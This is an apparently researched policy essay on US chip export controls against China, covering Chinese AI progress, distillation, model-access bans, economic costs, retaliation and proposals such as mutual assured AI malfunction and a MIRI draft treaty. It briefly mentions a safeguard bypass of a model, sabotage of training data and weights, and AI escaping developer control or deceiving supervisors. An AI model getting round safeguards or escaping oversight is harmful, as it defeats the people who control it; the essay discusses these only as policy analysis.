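
Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips is a serious problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 says that the model has less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his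 team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. These statements deserve some weight because companies usually dislike telling customers and investors that they are behind.

Lin's remark also suggests that a developer with few chips may train an excellent model but be unable to run many copies of it, which measured gaps between models don't capture. A country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of an equally demanding model, so it can carry out fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and launch fewer cyberattacks at once, even if its best model is only months behind.

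Developers can train good models on Chinese chips, though with more difficulty. In 2025 Huawei's engineers trained a large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of the company's Ascend processors. They reached about 30% of the chips' peak speed and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek-R1. The same year, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its next model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, keeping Huawei's for answering users' questions. Zhipu has since trained models entirely on Chinese chips. Developers are now probably limited more by how few chips Chinese factories can make than by the quality of each chip.

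### Copying, open methods and rented chips

Chinese models trail by somewhat less than the shortage of chips would suggest, assuming the older pace of progress. One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. This saves compute because the developer does not have to discover by trial and error what a good answer looks like.

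Most American companies forbid their customers to do this, and they block users in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used such accounts and networks of intermediaries. It concludes that "much of" China's apparent progress depends on copying.

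The evidence for copying is good, but nobody has measured how much it helps. If copying explained most of the progress of Chinese models, they should do worst where American companies refuse to answer, because there would be few outputs to copy. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it is close to the frontier in programming but far behind in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for the gap. GLM-5.3 fits less well because it matched Mythos Preview in hacking a month later, although Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to that model.

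Quick progress also has more ordinary causes. A follower knows that a result is possible and roughly how the leader achieved it, so it wastes less compute on failed ideas. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods and weights, which lets them learn from one another. American companies publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. If the leaders keep their best methods secret for long enough, m in the formula becomes larger for them than for their rivals, and the lag grows.

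Chinese companies have also rented advanced chips abroad, so models released before the November 2026 rule cannot show how well the companies would do without those chips.

If copying is the main explanation, the United States could slow China more by protecting its models than by withholding more chips. If the main explanation is that methods spread quickly, neither step would gain much time.

### Restricting access to models

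In 2026 the US government began to restrict models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, would have covered only transfers of the weights. The new restrictions covered even people who only send a model questions over the internet.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to okhodjaev's *The access list*, the order allows a developer to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing of model releases.

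Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its most capable model, Mythos 5, or the public version, Fable 5. The department had apparently learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not determine its customers' nationalities at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

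Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the reason for the ban. The company says that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that it found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argues that no developer can yet build safeguards that cannot be bypassed, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but the results for open models also suggest that banning one product would not keep the ability out of foreign hands for long.

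The letter's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on one power to control emerging technologies and another to keep goods from foreign military intelligence. The second names countries, such as China and Russia, but the Commerce Department applied the ban to citizens of every foreign country. It also treated answering a foreigner's questions as an export, contrary to BIS's long-standing advice on remote access. An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the ban.

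On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The general ban did not last, and a later version of Fable is now on public sale.

Controlling access to models has some advantages over controlling chips. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor and block users, which also makes distillation harder. But it has to know who its users are, and Chinese developers have already used false accounts. In an essay on the June order, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI and that the United States should regulate it at home instead. Banning foreign users also gives them a reason to choose Chinese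 models that they can download and keep. However, the House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models as well.

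## What do the controls cost, and do they build up the rival's industry?

The controls may delay China, but they also cost American companies sales. Critics argue that they do further harm over time, because a country that can't import chips has more reason to make its own. Economists have measured parts of both effects, though mostly for restrictions that are older or narrower than the chip rules.

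### American companies that lose a customer

The most detailed study of how the controls affect sellers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. It examines what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar lists.

They first estimated how each supplier's share price normally moved with the market, then compared that with how it moved after the announcement. The sample has 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. Over the next 20 days, the shares fell by 2.5% more than the market would explain, a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

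The researchers then followed the suppliers' accounts for three years and compared them with those of similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. Revenue fell by 8.6% and staff by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, and banks lent the suppliers less and charged them more. Investment in plant and equipment did not fall noticeably.

These suppliers gave up more business than the law required. They dropped unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often than before and found 60–68% fewer new ones, probably because they feared that goods would reach a listed company or that BIS would list these customers too. They did not find replacements at home or in allied countries.

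The $130 billion figure is a forecast by investors, and it depends heavily on a few very large companies. The fall in revenue is better evidence of a real loss. But most of these suppliers sold ordinary industrial and electronic goods in ordinary markets, and the data end around the time the chip rules began.

Chip companies may have fared better. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared 30 large ones. Those affected by the October 2022 rules raised their research spending by 68% over the following two years, while the others raised theirs by 27%. The affected companies also gained the most from the AI boom, so the difference doesn't mean that losing Chinese customers helps research.

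American companies now seem to expect less from the Chinese market. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that their patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields relative to others.

### How much has Nvidia lost?

Nvidia's clearest loss came from the H20 licence requirement of April 2025. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, less than it had feared, because it could reuse some of the materials. It later sold about $650 million of finished H20s to a buyer outside China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a report that put the sales lost in the following quarter at $8 billion.

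By late 2026 China accounted for little of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2% of the total. The company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

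The loss looks much larger if China would otherwise have kept its old share. At 20–25% of revenue, it would have been worth $23–29 billion in that quarter alone. But that assumes Nvidia could have made the extra chips. If it could not, Chinese buyers would have taken chips that other customers bought. A rough formula for the profit lost is

lost profit = S × (1 − r) × m

where S is the value of the blocked sales, r is the share of that production that other buyers take at the same price, and m is the profit margin before overheads, which is about 75% for Nvidia. If S is $25 billion and nobody else wants the chips, Nvidia loses about $19 billion a quarter. If other buyers take 90% of them, it loses $1.9 billion.

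For now r is probably close to 1. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow by 70% in its next financial year and warned of memory shortages (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026). It had promised to buy $160 billion worth of memory and other supplies, which suggests it was competing hard for parts (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). Nvidia can use memory that would have gone into chips for China in chips for customers elsewhere. If AI spending slumped, r would fall, and giving up the Chinese market would cost much more.

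Some of the lost sales also result from China's own decisions. The United States had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that China did not let in, so those lost sales are not a cost of American controls.

### Listed Chinese companies shrink

Chinese companies on the Entity List lose a lot of business. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 of them with similar unlisted companies. Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. The companies' ability to pay their debts did not change, but the sample includes only those that kept publishing accounts for at least three years, so it would miss many failures. The estimates could also exaggerate the damage, because a listed company can move business to a new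 affiliate that the data do not connect with it.

The studies disagree about how listing affects companies' research. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that listed companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents than similar companies, or 14.0% fewer after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no significant change in research spending, although the companies treated most strictly received more money from the Chinese government. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity rose by 16.58% in the year after listing.

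That last result may not reflect an increase in research. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by sales, so if sales fall by 14% and research spending stays the same, intensity rises by about 16%.

### Their suppliers gain

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Suppliers in third countries also sold more. ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to China for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

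The gains also seem to extend to research. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report that sanctions hurt the targeted companies and their customers, but companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned ones.

The strongest evidence that controls can stimulate a rival's industry comes from an older rule. In 2006 BIS drafted a list of 77 categories of dual-use goods to restrict for military uses in China, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

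Imports of the restricted goods fell by almost 90% from the United States and by 55% from the whole world, so other countries did not fill the gap. The affected companies then spent 49% more on research and applied for 41% more patents. Among the Chinese companies that already supplied these companies with the restricted goods, patents on related technology rose by 361%, though from a low base.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because BIS kept controls on the goods with the most military value, and the Chinese government may have been funding research in the same fields. Patents are also easier to produce than working products, especially as Chinese authorities were subsidising patent applications at the time.

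The difference between listing a company and restricting a product helps reconcile the two groups of studies. Listing a company damages it, whereas restricting a product across a country creates a market for anyone there who can make it. The chip controls mostly restrict products, which supports the critics. But they also restrict the machines that Chinese chipmakers need to serve that market, while the 2007 rule had no comparable restriction on production equipment for most goods.

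### China's growing share of its own market

Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. The research firm TrendForce forecast that month that Chinese suppliers would have about 40% of the market in 2025. It projects 50% for 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. At least nine Chinese companies, including Huawei, have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each.

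Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even if the industry is not growing any faster. If China makes one million chips and imports three million, the domestic share is 25%. If a control then blocks two million of the imports, the share rises to 50%, even though China makes no more chips than before. Output is therefore a better test than market share of whether the controls have backfired. Huawei's output has grown, but measured in computing power it is still under 4% of Nvidia's.

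Critics have better evidence from chipmaking machines, because foreign companies could still sell China many of the older types. Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls, despite years of state support. CSIS reports that their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales to China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have if Chinese factories were not phasing out American equipment. Most of the Chinese machines probably make older kinds of chips, so they do not yet replace the equipment needed to make AI chips.

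### What China would have done anyway

China began its present drive for self-sufficiency in chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule. It has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. It aimed to make 70% of the chips it uses by 2025 but reached only about 30%. Asia Society concludes from this that the controls did not create Beijing's ambition and only forced Chinese companies onto worse chips sooner.

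CSIS draws the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing that the controls solved a demand problem for Chinese chipmakers that subsidies had not. Beijing had pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but they resisted because foreign chips were better. Once there was a risk that Washington would cut off foreign chips at any time, buying Chinese ones protected companies against losing their supply.

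Both can be partly right, and simply comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate them, because China's research capacity was growing anyway. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) tracks that growth by matching scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the papers that contain them, country by country.

The loosening of the rules in 2025 was a partial test of whether Chinese companies were buying domestic chips only because they had no choice. If so, they should have gone back to Nvidia, and many wanted to. But the government told them to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", and it had already told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Renewed sales therefore did not restore the old dependence. Beijing may always have intended to shut out American chips, or the controls may have convinced it that it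 had to. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say which, and lifting the controls now would not settle the question.

It is also uncertain how far China's drive for chip self-sufficiency can go. The Cipher Brief reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency across the supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst it interviewed, thinks that might be possible for older chips and packaging but not for the processors that train AI.

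Even if the controls speed up Chinese production, the extra output could take years to make up for the blocked imports. Suppose China's output would grow by 50% a year without controls and by 70% with them, and that the controls block imports worth three times its present output. The extra production would exceed the blocked imports after about four years. But demand for computing power is growing quickly, and if the imports would also have grown by 50% a year, it would take about eleven years. These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate why someone who expects the decisive years of AI to come soon will worry less about stimulating Huawei than someone who expects a long competition.

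### Satellites and encryption

Two earlier American policies are often cited as warnings, and the first is the control of satellite exports. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped to investigate. Congress feared that their advice would improve China's missiles, so it required commercial satellites to be treated as weapons under export rules from March 1999. Companies then needed a State Department licence even to discuss technical details with customers in allied countries.

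The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from roughly 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the following decade. A European manufacturer advertised satellites free of restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies blamed export controls for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. A slump in telecommunications and stronger European competition also contributed to the decline in market share. Congress allowed the government to relax the controls in 2013, but not for China.

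The satellite rules were costly mainly because they applied to friendly buyers, who could get much the same product in Europe. No European company sells a substitute for Nvidia's chips, and most of Nvidia's foreign customers can still buy them. The licence requirement that the United States imposed on five more countries in November 2026 makes chip policy a little more like the satellite rules.

The government loosened its encryption rules before much damage was visible. For most of the 1990s, American companies could generally export only weak encryption, often with 40-bit keys, which a determined attacker could break by trying every key. In 1996 the National Academies warned that the policy could "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition", a passage that Liu and colleagues quote. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from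 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export strong encryption to most private customers after a technical review.

American companies went on to dominate browsers and operating systems, and foreign rivals never displaced them as feared. The change may have come in time, or the threat may never have been as great as the industry said. But many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick those sites into using it, by which time it was easy to break.

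Encryption is a poor guide to chips because a competent programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, but no one could build a chip factory in a few months from a published design. Encryption is more like AI models, which people can copy and download.

### Retaliation through metals and magnets

China can impose controls of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and disk drives. It also dominates the supply of several other minor metals that chipmakers need.

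On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules on chipmaking machines and memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The timing makes this the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The actual effect was probably smaller, because some metal still arrived through other countries. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico, for example, rose sharply.

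China's rare-earth controls of April 2025 did more visible harm. Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it ran short of magnets, and suppliers in Europe stopped production lines. But China imposed those controls in response to President Trump's tariffs, so it is wrong to blame chip policy for them, as critics sometimes do.

China announced its licensing requirements for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths in October 2025, ten days after BIS issued its rule on the affiliates of listed companies. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. The agreement spared American companies the worst of the shortage, but the United States gave up the affiliates rule for a year. That concession may be the most important loss from retaliation so far, though no estimate of lost output includes it.

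Rare earths also test the argument that controls build up a rival's industry, in this case with China imposing the restriction. China cut its export quotas in 2010. Work by Alfaro and others, summarised by Liu and colleagues, finds that the cuts encouraged new supplies and inventions elsewhere, but fifteen years later manufacturers still depended on Chinese magnets. A restriction can stimulate much research in the countries it hurts without ending their dependence.

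### Which costs are well measured

The H20 write-down is an accounting fact, and there is good evidence that listings reduce the revenue of both American suppliers and the listed Chinese companies. The evidence that Chinese suppliers gain is also fairly strong, since several studies using different methods have found this.

Claims that the controls cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars a year are much weaker, because they usually assume that Nvidia could not have sold the chips to anyone else. The claim that the controls created a Chinese competitor is weaker still. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips and machines, but no study has yet separated the controls' effect on AI chip production from that of Beijing's own policy.

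## Can controls aimed at a rival reduce a shared danger?

Some AI dangers threaten a country and its rival alike, such as a system that escapes its developer's control or a pathogen that terrorists design with a model's help. The spread of nuclear weapons was also a shared danger. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers worked together against third parties, and each policed its own allies and customers but kept its own weapons. With chip controls, by contrast, one of the two leading AI powers is acting against the other.

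The United States therefore has no partner in enforcing the controls. Moscow had its own reasons to keep plutonium away from Romania, but Beijing has little reason to stop a smuggler who brings chips into China. The controls also do not directly reduce the risk of an accident in an American laboratory.

Governments can still cooperate with a rival while denying it technology. CoCom kept advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union while the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT and set up the suppliers' group. Chip controls do not rule out a joint policy on AI, but they could make one easier or harder to reach.

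### Has any leader used its lead to slow down?

Supporters of the controls argue that a country can risk pausing for safety work only if it is well ahead of its rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By the earlier estimates, the chip controls account for two to five months of China's lag, so they could provide a good part of the time for such a pause.

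The nuclear precedent is discouraging. In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to give up its weapons once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States tested two more bombs that July while the talks continued, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

A few AI companies have slowed down a little. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models act as people intend). In a reply to the essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Other companies keep working during the delay, and a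 lead over China does not protect Anthropic from its American competitors. Anthropic probably made better use of a lead in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, since Zhipu took about four months to match the model at hacking.

The American government has mostly treated its lead as a reason not to slow down. In September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The controls may make it easier to be cautious, but so far hardly anyone has taken that opportunity.

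### Fewer developers and countable chips

Another argument for the controls is that a few developers can reach an agreement more easily than many. That is plausible, but the controls have not reduced the number of developers much. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba still train strong models. An agreement can also start without everyone who has the technology. France and China already had nuclear weapons when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, but they did not join until 1992.

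Any limit on AI training would require inspectors to know where the chips are, and export licences and location checks provide some of that information. But a ban also leads to smuggling, which creates a stock of chips that nobody has recorded. An inspector could trace a chip that Nvidia sold openly to a known Chinese company much more easily than one that arrived through a front company in Malaysia. Even the number of smuggled chips is uncertain, and the upper end of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lower end.

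### Racing, hiding and distrust

Critics expect a country that cannot buy a technology to race to develop its own. China did so after the Soviet Union told it in June 1959 that it would not deliver a promised sample bomb. China named its first bomb project "596" after that month and exploded a bomb in October 1964. The refusal may still have delayed China. It is also hard to tell how much the refusal spurred the project, because China had decided to build a bomb years earlier. The same difficulty arises with chips, because Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls.

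There is less evidence that export controls have driven Chinese AI research into secrecy. Iraq hid its nuclear work after Israel bombed its reactor, but Chinese AI companies still publish more of their methods and weights than American ones do. They have more reason to conceal their hardware, since admitting to using smuggled chips could expose their suppliers to prosecution.

Distrust is easier to document. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", citing American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that it did. Location checks could one day help both countries verify an agreement, but China first encountered them as part of a campaign to deny it chips. Both countries would be more likely to accept an inspection system that they had helped design.

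### Taiwan's factories as a brake on war

A war over Taiwan would probably stop the factories that make nearly all advanced AI chips, which gives both China and the United States an economic reason to avoid one. The controls may weaken China's reason, because China loses less from a stoppage if it already cannot buy the best chips. China could gain relative to the United States, because a stoppage would end most of Nvidia's output while SMIC could continue making processors for Huawei.

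That advantage would build up slowly. If China has about three million H100e and the United States about 30 million, Huawei would need some 30 years at its 2026 rate to close the gap. Chinese manufacturers also buy many permitted chips from Taiwan, and a war would disrupt all kinds of trade. The controls therefore seem to weaken China's incentive to avoid a war, but not remove it. There is no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders weigh chips against their claim to Taiwan, which is much older than the AI industry.

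The United States also depends on Taiwan for AI chips, which gives it a reason to defend the island. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to make the chips at home so that a crisis in Taiwan could not cut off its supply. Domestic production would make a blockade of the island less harmful to the United States, but would also give it less reason to prevent one.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

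Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a form of restraint that would bind both superpowers. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. A country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. They believe this situation already exists, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

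They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

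Burying a large data centre would offer limited protection. The authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage the data centre. They want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also recommend building the largest data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers. AI systems might do some of the inspections and report whether a project obeys the rules without revealing its code.

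A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose a country gains G if its project succeeds and loses C if a rival disables it, and let s be the chance that the rival does so in time. The project is not worth attempting if

s > G / (G + C)

A nuclear attacker risks losing its cities, so its potential loss (C) is enormous. If C is nine times the potential gain (G), a 10% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. A country that tries to build superintelligence may risk only an expensive data centre in pursuit of a lasting advantage over everyone else. If G is nine times C, a rival needs more than a 90% chance of stopping the project to deter it. MAIM therefore requires much more reliable threats than nuclear deterrence does, unless the rival is also ready to go to the top of the escalation ladder.

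Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, suggests that such reliability is hard to achieve. The computer worm probably destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. The attack did not start a war, which is somewhat reassuring about the risk of escalation. But the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on sabotage that can stop a superpower's most important project, possibly several times.

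Other writers doubt that the arrangement would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear limits that each side can monitor, and a rival able and willing to act. Bombing a data centre in peacetime would be a drastic step. Security must also be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for a foreign government to break in.

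*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that both governments would have to believe moving ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or war. The arrangement would probably be temporary, because better chips and methods would make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. According to the paper, the arrangement would still have some value because it could leave more time for safety research, and because an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

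Chip controls make this balance less stable. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power cannot expect to win by building faster, so it has more reason to rely on sabotage. China's motive to attack American AI projects therefore grows with the American lead.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to other countries, through a joint executive council.

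The draft limits the number of operations in a training run. The table's last column shows how many H100 chips could complete such a run in 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Operations in the training run | Rule | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Fewer than about 3 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | About 3 to 325 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than about 325 |

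These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum computing power they permit. Scher and colleagues set them cautiously because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites, and track every new chip from the factory. Customs records, power use, informers and surprise inspections would help them find hidden chips. The lowest estimate of smuggled chips is equivalent to 290,000 H100s. If someone concealed 1% of these, the equivalent of 2,900 H100s, they could complete a training run of the prohibited size in about ten days.

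Monitors would then have to check what the chips are doing, starting with whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. This has become harder to tell. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt problems many times, which makes much of training now look like running an existing model.

Better methods would also let developers do more with each permitted operation. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations will achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. The draft therefore bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. The research ban is probably the draft's weakest part, because research is harder for inspectors to track than chips, and enforcing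 the ban would require a lot of intrusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoriums because armies want the abilities that a moratorium would prohibit, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. The MIRI draft addresses part of this objection with detailed verification. It also allows the coalition to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions and other pressure fail, so the two proposals are more alike than they first appear.

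The draft would keep export controls but aim them at countries outside the coalition, which is much closer to how nuclear non-proliferation works. China would help run the controls and have its own reason to stop smugglers. The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead in return. Both countries would also forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, according to the draft.

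### Helping a rival avoid accidents

Rivals can also reduce a shared danger by exchanging safety technology. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States did this with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Much of his evidence concerns permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe, and American officials described the idea publicly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. The early locks were simple, so a general description was useful and gave away little about the weapons. Later locks were more complicated and sat deeper inside the bomb, so explaining them properly required long contact between weapons scientists, who also had to avoid revealing too much about their own designs.

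Ding argues that a shared interest in safety is not enough for rivals to cooperate on complicated technology, because experts on both sides also need an established working relationship. American and Russian scientists built one in the 1990s and worked together on nuclear security. American exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories began in 1994 but ended within five years amid accusations of spying, and the United States did not share the locks it uses on nuclear weapons with China.

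By this reasoning, methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen should be fairly easy to share, at least in outline. Methods for securing weights or detecting a model that deceives its supervisors may be harder to share, because a full explanation could reveal how the model works or how to defeat its safeguards. Chip controls do not forbid such exchanges, but suspicion of spying could end them, as it did in the 1990s.

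### What Trump and Xi have agreed

On 24 September 2026, before a summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Two days later, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

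Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the agreement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's announcement called it AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Ding's study suggests that rivals can share this sort of safety knowledge most easily.

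Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

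The most specific result was a commitment on military AI. In an interview, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears broader than what Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not describe any way to check the new commitment, and it is hard to inspect how much a commander relies on software.

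The meeting produced no public agreement on chips. The new American rule on remote access took effect that day, and China's official summary did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought farm trade would be much easier to settle than AI or chip controls.

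Neither leader cancelled these talks over the new rule, which suggests that chip controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. But the talks are weak evidence that the controls encourage cooperation, because neither government has accepted a limit on its own AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union also began modestly, with a hotline in 1963, and opened the NPT for signature five years later. However, the Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both of them, and the NPT mainly restricted other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
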